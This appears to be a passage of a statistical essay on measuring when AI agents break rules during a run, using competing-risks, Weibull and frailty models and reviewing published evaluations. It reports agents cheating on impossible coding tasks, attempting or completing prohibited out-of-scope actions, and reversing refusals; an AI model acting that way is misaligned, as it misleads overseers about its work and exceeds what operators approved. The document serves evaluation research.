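The gap can be large in real data. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data in the Presence of Competing Risks* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) reports on 16,237 heart-failure patients in Ontario, whose estimated chance of cardiovascular death within five years was 43.0% from Kaplan–Meier and 36.8% from the cumulative incidence function. In the Amsterdam HIV data that Putter and colleagues analyse, only one of two events can come first, yet the Kaplan–Meier estimates for them after 13 years were 0.567 and 0.496, which add up to more than one. The cumulative incidences were 0.408 and 0.375.

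Agent logs are likely to show a wider gap than these, because most runs are supposed to finish the task. With a violation hazard of 1% per step and a 9% chance of finishing at each step, the chance of a violation by step 50 is 10%, but one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 39%.

An agent that gives up sooner has a lower cumulative incidence of violations, even if each step is just as risky as before. Austin and colleagues found the same effect with cancer in their heart-failure patients. Cancer was associated with a clearly lower incidence of cardiac death (a ratio of 0.82), but with almost no difference in the rate of cardiac death among patients who were still alive (0.96), because cancer patients more often died of something else first. A prompt that appears to reduce violations might only be making the agent quit sooner, so an evaluator who compares two prompts should report the hazards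 of violating and of finishing as well as the cumulative incidences. The log-rank test, with finished runs counted as censored, compares the violation hazards. Putter and colleagues point to a similar test by Gray for comparing the cumulative incidences.

Satagopan, Ben-Porat, Berwick and colleagues (2004) explain in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* that one minus the cumulative incidence covers both subjects who avoided every event and those who had a competing event first. For the eight runs, the other 0.50 consists of two that finished and two that were still going, and only the two that finished are certain to remain free of violations.

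### How early finishes can produce a false rise

The hazard at each step is correct for the runs still going at that step, whatever the reason the others left. But the sequence of hazards is misleading if the analyst pools different tasks and reads it as the history of a typical run. Suppose that half of all runs are on easy tasks, which have a violation hazard of 1% per step and end at step 10. The other half are on hard tasks, which have a hazard of 3% per step and last 40 steps. The pooled hazard is about 1.9% at step 10, when the risk set contains both kinds of run, and rises to 3% at step 11, when only hard runs are left, even though no individual run's hazard has risen.

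Real tasks finish at different steps. If easy runs have a 10% chance of finishing at each step, the pooled hazard rises smoothly from 2.0% at step 1 to 2.4% at step 10, 2.7% at step 20 and 2.9% at step 40. An evaluator could easily mistake this rise for a sign that the agent grows careless as its context fills up.

Mixing easy and hard runs also makes the Kaplan–Meier estimate of violations too high. In the version where easy runs end at step 10, 40% of all runs have a violation by step 40, but one minus Kaplan–Meier is 67%. Even if the easy runs had continued through step 40 at 1% per step, the pooled share would be 52%. Kaplan–Meier gives 67% because it assumes that the easy runs, had they continued, would have had violations at the same rate as the remaining hard runs.

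Estimating the hazard separately for easy and hard tasks removes the false rise and gives a flat 1% and a flat 3%. Putter and colleagues note that censoring only needs to be independent of risk among subjects with the same measured characteristics, and the obvious characteristic here is the task. In a regression on the run-and-step table, the analyst can give each task its own set of step intercepts. This requires a lot of data, so with only a few runs per task it is more practical to add a single indicator for each task or to group tasks of similar difficulty. The analyst should group tasks by something known before the run, such as how long the task takes a human. Grouping by run length is risky because a violation can change that length, for instance when an agent finishes early by cheating.

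Stratifying by task does not account for differences between runs of the same task. These differences can distort the hazard in the other direction, because high-risk runs leave the risk set early, which makes the hazard appear to fall.

Studies of coding agents suggest that this kind of mixing is common. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar et al., 2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) also found that failed runs were longer for every agent it studied, but when it compared different agents on the same task, the agents that succeeded took about 10% more steps than those that failed. Harder tasks produce longer runs whether or not the agent succeeds, so the pooled comparison mostly reflected difficulty. Part of the reversal may come from stronger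 agents working more thoroughly, since the second comparison is between agents. Both studies measure task failure rather than rule violations, but a pooled link between run length and violations could also reflect task difficulty.

### Bouke's model of competing endings

Bouke puts these endings into a single model in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*. At each step, which Bouke calls an attempt, a run can end in one of three ways:

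- it completes the task within its approved limits;
- it stops safely, which means that the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a human and takes no further action;
- it ends in a "scope escape", an action that takes effect outside what the operator approved.

A monitor that halts runs adds a fourth way for a run to end. A run that uses up its budget of K steps counts as censored. Bouke defines scope escapes, one kind of violation, by the resources an agent acts on. Including forbidden edits to a permitted file would require a wider definition.

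Write e, s, g and d for the hazards of escape, completion, safe stopping and a monitor's stop, and h for their sum. If none of them changes during the run, the chance of an escape by step K is

I(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

With an unlimited budget, this approaches e/h, the escape hazard's share of the total. For example, an agent with an escape hazard of 0.1% per step, a completion hazard of 4% and a safe-stopping hazard of 0.9% has a 0.1/5, or 2%, chance of eventually escaping. If it cannot complete the task within its limits, the completion hazard s is zero and the chance rises to 0.1/1, or 10%, with the escape hazard unchanged. If the agent also never stops by itself and no monitor halts it, it will eventually escape. Bouke therefore treats safe stopping as one of the main variables, although most evaluations do not count it as an outcome.

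The formula can also be solved for the largest budget that keeps the chance of an escape below a tolerance. For the agent in this example, a tolerance of 1% allows at most 13 steps, and a tolerance of 2% or more allows any number of steps. Bouke stresses that such a bound depends on the hazards being constant and not changing with the budget.

The escape hazard is the product of two probabilities:

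e(t) = a(t) × b(t)

Here a(t) is the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope at step t, and b(t) is the probability that the attempt takes effect. Suppose runs at risk contribute 1,000 steps, with 30 blocked attempts and 10 that take effect. Then a is 4%, b is 25% and the escape hazard e is 1%. Halving either a or b halves e, but instruction and training act mainly on a, while permissions and isolation act mainly on b. A filter like the one Zhao and colleagues built sets b to zero for the actions it covers, but a can still be measured. Bouke warns that the split does not cleanly separate agent from environment, because what an agent attempts depends on what the environment offers and which earlier attempts it blocked.

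Published rates rarely allow this split. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%. Half of the runs with an attempt therefore included a completed violation. These rates count runs rather than attempts, so if many runs contained several attempts, the chance that any single attempt succeeded was lower than one half.

Safe stopping raises a similar problem. Bouke discusses ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks in one part of the benchmark, and on 9% once it could flag a task for a human. The drop may mean that the agent stopped more often, or that the new option made it less inclined to try cheating. The published rates are compatible with both explanations because ImpossibleBench did not record stops as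 a separate outcome.

Bouke sets three conditions for estimating the model from logs. First, the budget must be a limit fixed by the design, so that running out of it is harmless censoring. Second, the chance b that a try takes effect must be known or under the evaluator's control, for example in a sandbox where every forbidden action works. A log that records blocked and completed tries separately also yields a and b. Third, the unit that counts as a step must be fixed in advance and be the same in every condition. Separately, an agent that knows its budget may behave differently as it nears the limit, so estimates made with a known limit of 20 steps are valid up to step 20 but may not hold for a run with a limit of 50.

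The model covers a run only up to its first ending, so it handles temporary stops poorly. Bouke discusses HopRefusalBench, a test of search agents in which further searching overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of initially correct refusals. An analyst who treats a refusal as final would miss any violation the agent commits after reversing it.

### What 102 evaluations record

Bouke checked whether 102 published evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 meet these conditions. In each one, an agent takes more than one step and the researchers measure behaviour such as unauthorised actions, shortcuts or stopping on impossible tasks.

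| What the evaluation records or releases | Evaluations, of 102 |
|---|---|
| Step-level records of runs | 20 in full, 6 in part |
| An out-of-scope effect or a breach of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of these outcomes, with safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 20 |
| Blocked tries separately from completed ones | 11 fully, 12 partly |
| An exhausted budget separately from failure | 10 fully, 10 partly |
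| Whether the agent knew its budget | 10 |

The published results of 79 evaluations do not separate an exhausted budget from failure, so readers cannot tell which runs were still at risk at a given step. Another obstacle is that evaluations measure steps in different units. Bouke counted 17, from a tool call to a minute of clock time. Of the 26 evaluations that release some or all of their step-level records, Bouke judges that 11 could be used to estimate the escape hazard, nine the split between a and b, and three the safe-stopping hazard, in some cases only after relabelling the logs. None records every field that the full model needs. The closest is a study of reasoning effort with 840 runs, which separates exhausted budgets from failures and blocked attempts from completed ones, but has no outcome for stopping.

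Bouke acknowledges several weaknesses in the audit. One person extracted the answers. When a second reader independently checked a sample of 30 evaluations, the two agreed on the unit of a step, and on whether step-level records were available, in only half of the cases. They agreed on whether an exhausted budget was separate from failure in roughly three quarters. Bouke then went back to the original sources for 50 evaluations, including all those that could release step-level records, and changed the first answer in 108 of 550 decisions, about one in five. The other 52 evaluations were read only once.

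Two of the rows count an unreported practice as a "no", so an evaluation that kept exhausted budgets apart without mentioning it would be among the 79. The corpus contains only what Bouke's search found and is not exhaustive, and only 67 of the 102 sources were read in full. Bouke recalculated the main counts with every partial or unclear answer resolved one way and then the other. Even under the most favourable reading, no evaluation meets all the conditions, so that finding is more robust than any single count in the table.

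The model is mostly untested. Bouke ran the estimator on a small local language model to check that the code worked, and drew no conclusions about how agents behave. The paper therefore does not estimate how any agent's escape hazard changes from step to step.

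## The Weibull shape parameter as a test for a flat, rising or falling hazard

The Nelson–Aalen plot shows by its curvature whether risk rises or falls during a run. The Weibull distribution, a standard model for the lifetimes of machine parts, reduces that curvature to a single number, the *shape parameter* k. Its cumulative hazard is (t/λ)^k, so the survival function and the hazard are

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

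h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1)

The scale λ is the step by which about 63% of runs would have a violation if none ended early. The hazard here is a rate per step, which is almost the same as a probability when it is small. The ratio of the hazards at two steps depends only on k: it is the ratio of the steps raised to the power k − 1. At k = 1.5, the hazard at step 100 is 10^0.5, or 3.2, times the hazard at step 10. At k = 0.7 it is 10^(−0.3), or half. At k = 1 the two are equal. The table compares three values of k, with λ set so that half of the runs have a violation by step 20:

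| k | Hazard at step 100, relative to step 10 | Runs with a violation by step 10 | By step 20 | By step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 35% | 50% | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 22% | 50% | 86% |

The hazard changes by a fixed factor for every tenfold increase in the number of steps, so its relative change per step is largest early on. At k = 1.5, it rises 3.2-fold from step 1 to step 10 and another 3.2-fold from step 10 to step 100.

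Notation differs between textbooks and software. The textbook chapter *Parametric Survival Distributions* writes the hazard as λγt^(γ−1). Its γ is the k used here, but its λ differs from the λ used here and rises with risk. Some regression software prints σ = 1/k, so a σ below 1 means a rising hazard, and an analyst who mistakes σ for k will get the direction wrong.

### Fitting k when most runs are clean

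A run with a first violation at step t contributes h(t) × S(t) to the likelihood, because it stayed clean up to that step and then broke a rule. A run that ended clean contributes only S(t). The log-likelihood is therefore

log L = Σ log h(tᵢ) over runs with a violation − Σ (tᵢ/λ)^k over all runs

Runs that finished their tasks enter this sum the same way as runs that hit a step limit, so the resulting S(t) has the same limited meaning as a Kaplan–Meier curve with competing events.

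For any given k, the best λ^k is the sum of the tᵢ^k divided by the number of violations, so only k has to be searched. For the eight-run log from the earlier sections, k = 1 gives λ = 83/4 = 20.75, a flat hazard of 4.8% per step. The likelihood is highest at k = 1.36 and λ = 18.3.

To test whether the hazard is flat, the analyst compares the log-likelihood at k = 1 (−16.13) with that at k = 1.36 (−15.89). Twice the difference is 0.48 (p = 0.49), far below the chi-square threshold of 3.84, so the eight runs with four violations provide no evidence of a rising hazard.

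The same k can be convincing evidence of a rising hazard in a larger data set. Rocke (2021), in *Parametric Survival Models*, fits a Weibull regression to 42 patients in two treatment groups, 30 of whom had the event. The estimate of log σ is −0.312 with a standard error of 0.147, so σ is 0.73 and k is 1.37. The p-value for log σ = 0, which is equivalent to k = 1, is 0.034. The 95% interval for k runs from 1.02 to 1.82, compared with roughly 0.6 to 3.0 for the eight runs. Both calculations, like Greenwood's formula, assume independent observations.

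Before relying on any k, the analyst should check that the Weibull curve fits at all. Taking logarithms of the survival function twice gives

log(−log S(t)) = k log t − k log λ

If the Weibull model holds, a plot of log(−log Ŝ(t)) against log t is a straight line with slope k. For the eight runs, the slope is 1.6 between steps 3 and 7 and 1.0 between steps 7 and 12, but three points are too few to judge whether the line is straight. Bends are clearer in the patterns from the first section's table. When the risk jumps from 1.0% to 5.8% after step 10, the slope is 1 up to step 10 and about 2.8 from there to step 20. When the risk drops from 5.8% to 1.0% instead, the slope goes from 1 to about 0.2. Such a bend means that no single k describes the hazard. The logarithmic axis gives steps 1 to 10 as much room as steps 10 to 100, so a few early violations can dominate the plot.

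### The discrete-time version

The formulas above treat time as continuous, so they place a violation in step 3 at exactly time 3.0, but a log records only that it happened during that step. The difference affects the estimate of k when there are few steps. Fitting the eight runs with the probability of a violation between the end of one step and the end of the next gives k = 1.25 rather than 1.36.

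The run-and-step table offers an easy way to make this correction. Under a Weibull model, the cumulative hazard added during step t is (t^k − (t − 1)^k)/λ^k, which is close to k(t − ½)^(k−1)/λ^k. The probability of a violation during the step is one minus the exponential of minus that amount, so

log(−log(1 − h(t))) = a + b log(t − ½), with k = 1 + b

The transformation on the left is the complementary log-log, and standard regression software fits it to the table's column of zeros and ones. A coefficient b of 0.5 means k = 1.5, and testing whether b = 0 tests whether the hazard is flat. Many analysts use log(t) instead of log(t − ½). This makes little difference after the first few steps, but at k = 1.5 it overstates the model's hazard at step 1 by about half.

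Rodríguez derives the same transformation for covariates in teaching notes on discrete-time hazards. If a condition multiplies the continuous-time hazard by a constant factor, the probability of getting through a step without the event is the baseline probability raised to the power of that factor. The complementary log-log turns the exponent into an added term, so a coefficient estimated from steps of any length is comparable with one from a continuous-time model. The logistic regression that Bogdanov and colleagues applied to their game lacks this property, but at hazards of 1% or 2% per step the two regressions give nearly the same results.

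Their regression has a separate intercept for each step, so it also allows a test of whether the hazard follows a Weibull curve. In a 20-step log, this free version has 20 intercepts and the Weibull version has two parameters, so the likelihood-ratio statistic has 18 degrees of freedom. If the free version fits much better, the hazard varies in ways that k does not describe. Steps with no violations have no finite intercept, so the analyst has to merge them with neighbouring steps before running the test.

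### Shapes that one number misses

A Weibull hazard can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay flat. Suppose an agent is careless at first, becomes more careful, and then takes shortcuts as its budget runs out, so that its hazard is 5% in steps 1–5, 1% in steps 6–15 and 8% in steps 16–20. A Weibull model fitted to a very large number of such runs gives k of about 0.97. An evaluator who looked only at k would call this hazard flat, although it changes eightfold within the run. Even with 100 runs, a test of k = 1 would reject a flat hazard only slightly more often than the 5% expected from false alarms alone.

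A sudden jump produces a different error. In the pattern where the hazard moves from 1.0% to 5.8% after step 10, the best-fitting k is about 2. This correctly indicates a rising hazard, but the fitted hazard climbs smoothly from 0.2% at step 1 to 3% at step 10 and 6% at step 20. A reader of that curve would look for gradual deterioration rather than for whatever happened at step 11, such as context compaction or a reminder from the software. A single k also cannot describe a hazard with two peaks, like the one that Bogdanov and colleagues observed for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small.

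The simplest alternative is a *piecewise-constant* hazard. The analyst splits the run into intervals and, for each one, divides the number of first violations by the number of run-steps at risk. For the eight runs, this gives 1/38 (2.6%) in steps 1–5, 2/23 (8.7%) in steps 6–10 and 1/22 (4.5%) in steps 11–20. In the example of the agent that is careless at both ends, comparing a flat hazard with a model that has the three correct intervals would give a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 35 in 100 runs, against a threshold of 5.99. That figure is optimistic because it assumes the analyst chose the right boundaries in advance. Choosing them after looking at the data makes the test reject a flat hazard too often. Known events in the run, such as the first compaction, make good boundaries.

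A spline hazard avoids the artificial steps of a piecewise hazard by replacing the straight line in log t with a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces. The Weibull model is the special case in which the curve is straight, so a likelihood-ratio test can compare the two. Rodríguez (2018), in *Survival Analysis*, warns that a hazard obtained by differencing the cumulative hazard is very spiky and usually needs smoothing. A spline provides the smoothing, but it can bend sharply at late times, when few runs remain. In general, piecewise hazards are easier to check against raw counts, while splines are better at locating a turning point. Each extra interval or bend needs more violations, so a sparse log may only have enough to estimate k. Adding the square of log t to the regression is a reasonable compromise, because its one extra coefficient can detect a hazard that falls and then rises.

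Predictive accuracy does not show which shape is right either. Li and colleagues used cross-validation to compare Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic models of chatbots under pressure to abandon a correct answer, and the Weibull model performed best. But on held-out conversations, the Weibull and log-normal models had the same average prediction error (an integrated Brier score of 0.180), and the log-logistic model scored 0.187. A log-normal hazard always rises to a peak and then falls, so models with incompatible shapes predicted about equally well over eight turns. Li and colleagues describe the risk as accelerating, but they do not report the fitted k, which would show how fast.

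### How k depends on the clock

Measuring time on a different clock can reverse the conclusion about whether the hazard rises or falls. If a second clock u grows as a power of the number of steps t, so that u ∝ t^a, then the cumulative hazard (t/λ)^k is proportional to u^(k/a). The distribution is still Weibull, but its shape parameter is k/a instead of k.

The most important case for agents is time measured in tokens processed, because every step resends the whole history unless the software compacts it. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the model has processed 55,000 tokens after 10 steps and about 5 million after 100. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a is 2 and k in tokens is half of k in steps. An agent with k = 1.5 in steps has k = 0.75 in tokens. Its hazard per step rises 3.2-fold between steps 10 and 100, but its hazard per token falls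 to about a third, because step 100 processes ten times as many tokens as step 10. A hazard that is flat per token corresponds to k = 2 in steps.

The persistence experiment of Lee and colleagues fits this approximation, since its 3.7-fold rise in input tokens is close to the square of its 1.9-fold rise in tool calls. Once the software compacts the context, the history shrinks and the token count no longer follows a power of the steps, so a hazard that is Weibull in steps is not Weibull in tokens.

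Context length, the number of tokens in the window at a given step, by contrast grows in proportion to the number of steps as long as nothing removes old text, so k stays the same. An analyst should therefore say whether "tokens" means context length or the running total.

Steps and tokens are equally valid clocks. A reviewer deciding which steps to read needs the hazard per step, while an operator who pays and plans by the token may prefer the hazard per token. But the claim that the risk of a violation rises during a run is incomplete without the unit, because two studies with different clocks can report k on opposite sides of 1 for the same agent.

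### Task failure and human time in METR's data

The best-known estimates of k for language model agents come from task-failure data that METR, a research non-profit, collected to measure *time horizons*. METR gives agents mostly software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled human. An agent's 50% horizon is the human time of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is the human time of those it completes 80% of the time. METR estimates both by fitting a curve of success probability against the logarithm of human time.

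The constant hazard per human minute that Ord proposed in 2025 corresponds to k = 1. Under that model, the 80% horizon should be log(0.8)/log(0.5) = 0.322 of the 50% horizon. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord also argued for preferring the simpler model by default, since its exponential curve has one parameter, METR's log-logistic curve has two, and they fitted about equally well.

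A constant hazard fitted the results for humans less well. People succeeded on about half of tasks that took 1.5 hours and on more than 20% of tasks that took 12 hours. Ord's essay gives 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. Under a constant hazard the rate halves every 1.5 hours, which is eight times in 12 hours, so the prediction is 0.5^8, or 0.4%. The departure from a constant hazard is therefore much larger than the essay suggests.

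In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to the same kind of data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports the estimates as k near 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord accepted the finding on 4 February, explaining in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a two-parameter curve always fits at least as well as its one-parameter special case.

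The value of k has large consequences for high reliability:

| k | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Success on tasks eight times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1/69 | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 1/200 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 1/1,200 | 9% |
| 0.37 | 0.05 | 1/93,000 | 22% |

With k = 0.37, the Weibull curve reproduces the human success rate of over 20% at 12 hours. But it also puts the human 99% horizon at 0.06 seconds (1/93,000 of 1.5 hours), which is implausibly short. The model therefore describes the middle and long end of the human data fairly well but fails for very short tasks. Ord notes that for agents, the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth of what METR's log-logistic curve implies, and the data do not clearly favour either curve.

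A falling hazard also changes how to interpret progress between models. Doubling λ in a Weibull model doubles every horizon and multiplies the hazard at a given time by 2^(−k). At k = 0.6, this cuts the hazard by about a third. In the web version of the 2025 essay, Ord argues that doubling all horizons must halve the hazard at every point in time, whatever the shape of the survival curve, but that is true only for a constant hazard.

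Estimates of k from these curves are sensitive to a few data points. METR (2026), in a note on modelling assumptions, changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The fitted logistic curve became much steeper, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled. The same failures on easy tasks lower k in a Weibull fit, so a k below 1 may be largely due to a few such failures. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, and METR estimates that only 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When METR tested the curves on task families left out of the fitting, the Weibull curve did about as well as most of the logistic ones, and the best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model.

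Even a good two-parameter fit may have the wrong shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a spline in log human time whose shape all the models share. The spline predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for the models. METR had tried splines without success, which Nguyen and Fithian think was probably because it fitted a separate one for each model. A study of violations with few events per agent could also pool its data, fitting one flexible hazard shape for all agents and a separate level for each, if a common shape is plausible.

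None of these analyses has data on when a run failed. Nguyen and Fithian describe each row of the data as holding the AI, the task, the run number, success or failure, and the task's human time. The time the AI took is not used. A failure on a two-hour task counts as a failure somewhere before two hours, whether the agent went wrong in its first step or its last. The survival curve therefore treats success on a ten-minute task as if it were survival through the first ten minutes of a longer one. Zhao proves that, because tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted k below 1 can occur even when the hazard within every task is constant or rising.

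The time in such a curve is also human time. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limitations, stresses that a time horizon is an amount of human labour, not the length of time that an AI can work independently. The k from the curve would carry over to steps only if the number of steps were proportional to human time. If an agent's steps grew with the square root of human time, so that a task that takes a person four times as long took the agent only twice as many steps, k = 0.6 in human minutes would become k = 1.2 in steps.

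## Why pooled runs can show a falling hazard that no single run has

Suppose that half of an agent's runs have a hazard of 1% per step and the other half have 10%, and that neither hazard ever changes. An evaluator who pools the runs will see a hazard that falls from 5.5% at step 1 to 2.2% at step 21. High-risk runs soon break a rule and leave the risk set, so the runs that remain are mostly the low-risk ones:

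| Step | Low-risk runs still at risk, of 100 | High-risk runs still at risk, of 100 | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 5.5% |
| 11 | 90 | 35 | 3.5% |
| 21 | 82 | 12 | 2.2% |
| 41 | 67 | 1 | 1.2% |

The pooled hazard falls even without competing events, because violations remove the risky runs. This is the opposite of the false rise that appears when easy runs finish early. On the plot of log(−log S) against log t, the slope is 0.92 between steps 1 and 10, 0.69 between steps 10 and 20, and 0.51 between steps 20 and 40. A Weibull model fitted to the pooled runs would give k below 1, although k is exactly 1 in every run.

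If every run has a flat hazard, the pooled hazard drops from one step to the next by the variance of the hazards in the risk set, divided by the share of those runs that get through the step without a violation. At step 1 this is 0.045²/0.945, or 0.21 percentage points. The fall stops only when the runs still at risk all have the same hazard.

The pooled hazard is still the right number for some decisions, since a reviewer with time to read only a few steps of each run will find the most violations in the opening steps, whatever the cause of the pattern. But it is a poor predictor of what happens when someone changes the runs. Suppose a filter blocks every violation in steps 1 to 10. The high-risk runs then stay in the risk set, and the hazard at step 11 is 5.5% instead of 3.5%. An evaluator relying on the old curve would expect 25% of runs to have a violation in steps 11 to 20, but 37% would.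 The filter would seem to have made the agent worse in later steps, although no run's hazard had changed.

The effect of restarting an agent depends on why some runs are riskier than others. Suppose the evaluator splits each 40-step job into two 20-step runs. If the risk comes from the task, such as an ambiguous instruction, both runs have the same risk, and 34% of jobs have no violations with or without the split. If the risk comes from something that varies between runs, such as the plan the agent chooses at the start, the second run can be high-risk even if the first was not, and only 22% of jobs have no violations. An evaluator can't distinguish these explanations using logs with only one run per job.

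### The gamma-frailty formula

A lasting difference in risk between runs is called *frailty*. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed the idea for human populations. In its simplest form, each run has the hazard Z × h(t). Here h(t) is the hazard of a run with average frailty, and Z is a number that stays fixed during the run and varies between runs with mean 1 and variance θ. If Z follows a gamma distribution, a common model for positive quantities, the average over runs has an exact solution:

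S(t) = (1 + θH(t))^(−1/θ)

pooled hazard at t = h(t) / (1 + θH(t))

H(t) is the cumulative hazard of a run with average frailty. The average Z among the runs still at risk is 1/(1 + θH(t)), so the pooled hazard is the average run's hazard multiplied by the average frailty of the runs that remain. If θ is zero, all runs are alike and the pooled hazard is correct for each one. If θ = 1 and the average run has a flat hazard of 5% per step, H is 1 after 20 steps and the pooled hazard has halved to 2.5%.

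The formula treats time as continuous, which is accurate enough for hazards of a few percent. It also depends on the gamma assumption, which the two-group example doesn't meet. With that example's θ of 0.67, the formula gives a hazard of 3.2% at step 21 instead of the correct 2.2%.

Frailty can also make the pooled hazard fall while the hazard of every run rises. If the average run has a Weibull hazard with k above 1, the pooled hazard rises at first, then starts to fall once a share 1 − k^(−1/θ) of the runs have had a violation. For k = 1.5 and θ = 1, that share is one third. As t grows, the pooled hazard approaches k/(θt), so it roughly halves whenever the number of steps doubles, however large k is.

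Vaupel and colleagues found the same distortion in mortality statistics, where standard life tables underestimate how fast individuals age. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, point out that it also applies to animals and machines, because the individuals at highest risk tend to leave the group first.

Statistical software can estimate k and θ together from the times of first violations, but the estimates depend heavily on the assumption that frailty follows a gamma distribution. Other frailty distributions can produce the same survival curve with a different k.

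### When violations are rare

It is tempting to assume that frailty does not matter for a well-behaved agent. If only 1% of runs ever have a violation, the risk set hardly changes, and the runs at step 21 are almost the same as the runs at step 1. This is correct when the risk is spread over many runs, but not when a few runs carry all of it. The table compares three agents with rare violations:

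| Who carries the risk | Pooled hazard at step 1 | At step 21 | Runs with a violation by step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the runs at 0.01% per step, half at 0.1% | 0.055% | 0.055% | 1.1% |
| 10% of runs at 1% per step, the rest at zero | 0.10% | 0.083% | 1.8% |
| 1% of runs at 10% per step, the rest at zero | 0.10% | 0.012% | 0.9% |

In the last row the pooled hazard falls by a factor of eight, although 99% of the runs never break a rule and the hazard of the remaining 1% is flat. The bias can be large even when violations are rare because, in the gamma formula, it depends on the product θH. Rare violations make H small, but concentrating them in a few runs makes θ large. After 20 steps, θH is only 0.007 in the first row, where θ is 0.67, and 2 in the last row, where θ is 99. The pooled hazard falls as the risky runs have their first violation and leave the risk set, however many other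 runs there are.

Rule-breaking by a capable agent could plausibly look like the last row. A few tasks may offer an obvious shortcut or have a rule that makes the work impossible, while the others give the agent no reason to cheat. Salle and colleagues saw early cheating in Claude Opus 4.6. The model may have become more careful later, or a minority of its runs may have been prone to cheating from the start, and the timing of the violations cannot show which.

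Rerunning the tasks that had a violation is a quick way to check whether the falling hazard comes from differences between tasks. If only 1% of tasks have any risk, as in the last row, a rerun of a task that had a violation has an 88% chance of another by step 20. If all tasks have the same risk and it really does fall during a run, the chance is 0.9%, the same as for any other task. A low violation rate in the reruns does not rule out frailty, however, because the agent's random choices can also make some runs riskier than others.

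### Why a time-horizon curve fits flat, rising and falling hazards

The same problem arises in METR's time-horizon data, where the event is task failure and time is measured by how long the task takes a human. Ord, who later accepted that agents' hazards decline, warned in a footnote to the 2025 essay that some tasks may be inherently easier than others per unit of time. Averaging over such tasks would make the combined hazard decline even if each task's hazard were constant.

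Zhao gives a mathematical account of how much METR's curve of success against human time leaves open. The fitted curve is log-logistic:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/m)^β)

Here t is human time, m is the 50% horizon, and the slope β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose each task has a constant hazard λ, and λ varies across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/m. Averaging exp(−λt) over this distribution gives 1/(1 + t/m), which is exactly the log-logistic curve with β = 1. The hazard of this curve falls steadily with t even though the hazard within each task is constant.

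Consider tasks with cumulative hazard Z × (t/s)^k, where k and the scale s are the same for every task and the frailty Z varies between tasks. Some distribution of Z produces a pooled log-logistic survival curve with slope β if and only if k is at least β. The same condition holds for a pooled Weibull curve with shape β. Mixing easy and hard tasks can make the drop in success more gradual but not steeper, so the fitted slope is a lower limit on k.

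If β is below 1, the data are therefore consistent with a falling hazard (k between β and 1), a constant one or a rising one. If β is exactly 1, they are consistent with a constant or a rising hazard, and if β is above 1, only with a rising one. The slope β can be calculated from a model's published 50% and 80% horizons, and it is at most 1 when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, put β almost exactly at 1, so a rising hazard fits them as well as the constant one that Ord proposed.

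In a simulation where each task had a constant hazard but difficulty varied widely between tasks, the usual Weibull fit gave a shape parameter k of 0.53. That is below every value Hamilton found for leading models, so those values are weak evidence about how the hazard changes within a task.

### How two runs of the same task recover k

Repeated runs supply the missing information. Suppose an agent has a probability p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k) of completing a task of length t. If two runs of the task are independent, the probability that both succeed is

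p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The probability that two runs of a task both succeed equals the probability that a single run succeeds on a task with the same difficulty Z that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every Z, so it also holds after averaging over tasks, whatever the distribution of difficulty. If task length is plotted in doublings, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k toward shorter tasks.

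If the hazard is flat, the shift is one doubling: succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the shift is smaller. The table uses a curve with β = 0.8 and looks at tasks exactly as long as the 50% horizon:

| k | Hazard within each task | One run succeeds | Both of two runs succeed | Length of single-run task that is equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
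| 0.8 | falling | 50% | 33% | 2.4 times |
| 1 | flat | 50% | 36% | 2 times |
| 2 | rising | 50% | 43% | 1.4 times |

If all tasks of this length were equally hard, both runs would succeed 25% of the time. The more consistently the agent succeeds or fails on the same task, the more of the curve's decline must come from differences between tasks, and the larger k must be within each task to compensate. The differences in the table are only a few percentage points, so the method needs many tasks with several runs each.

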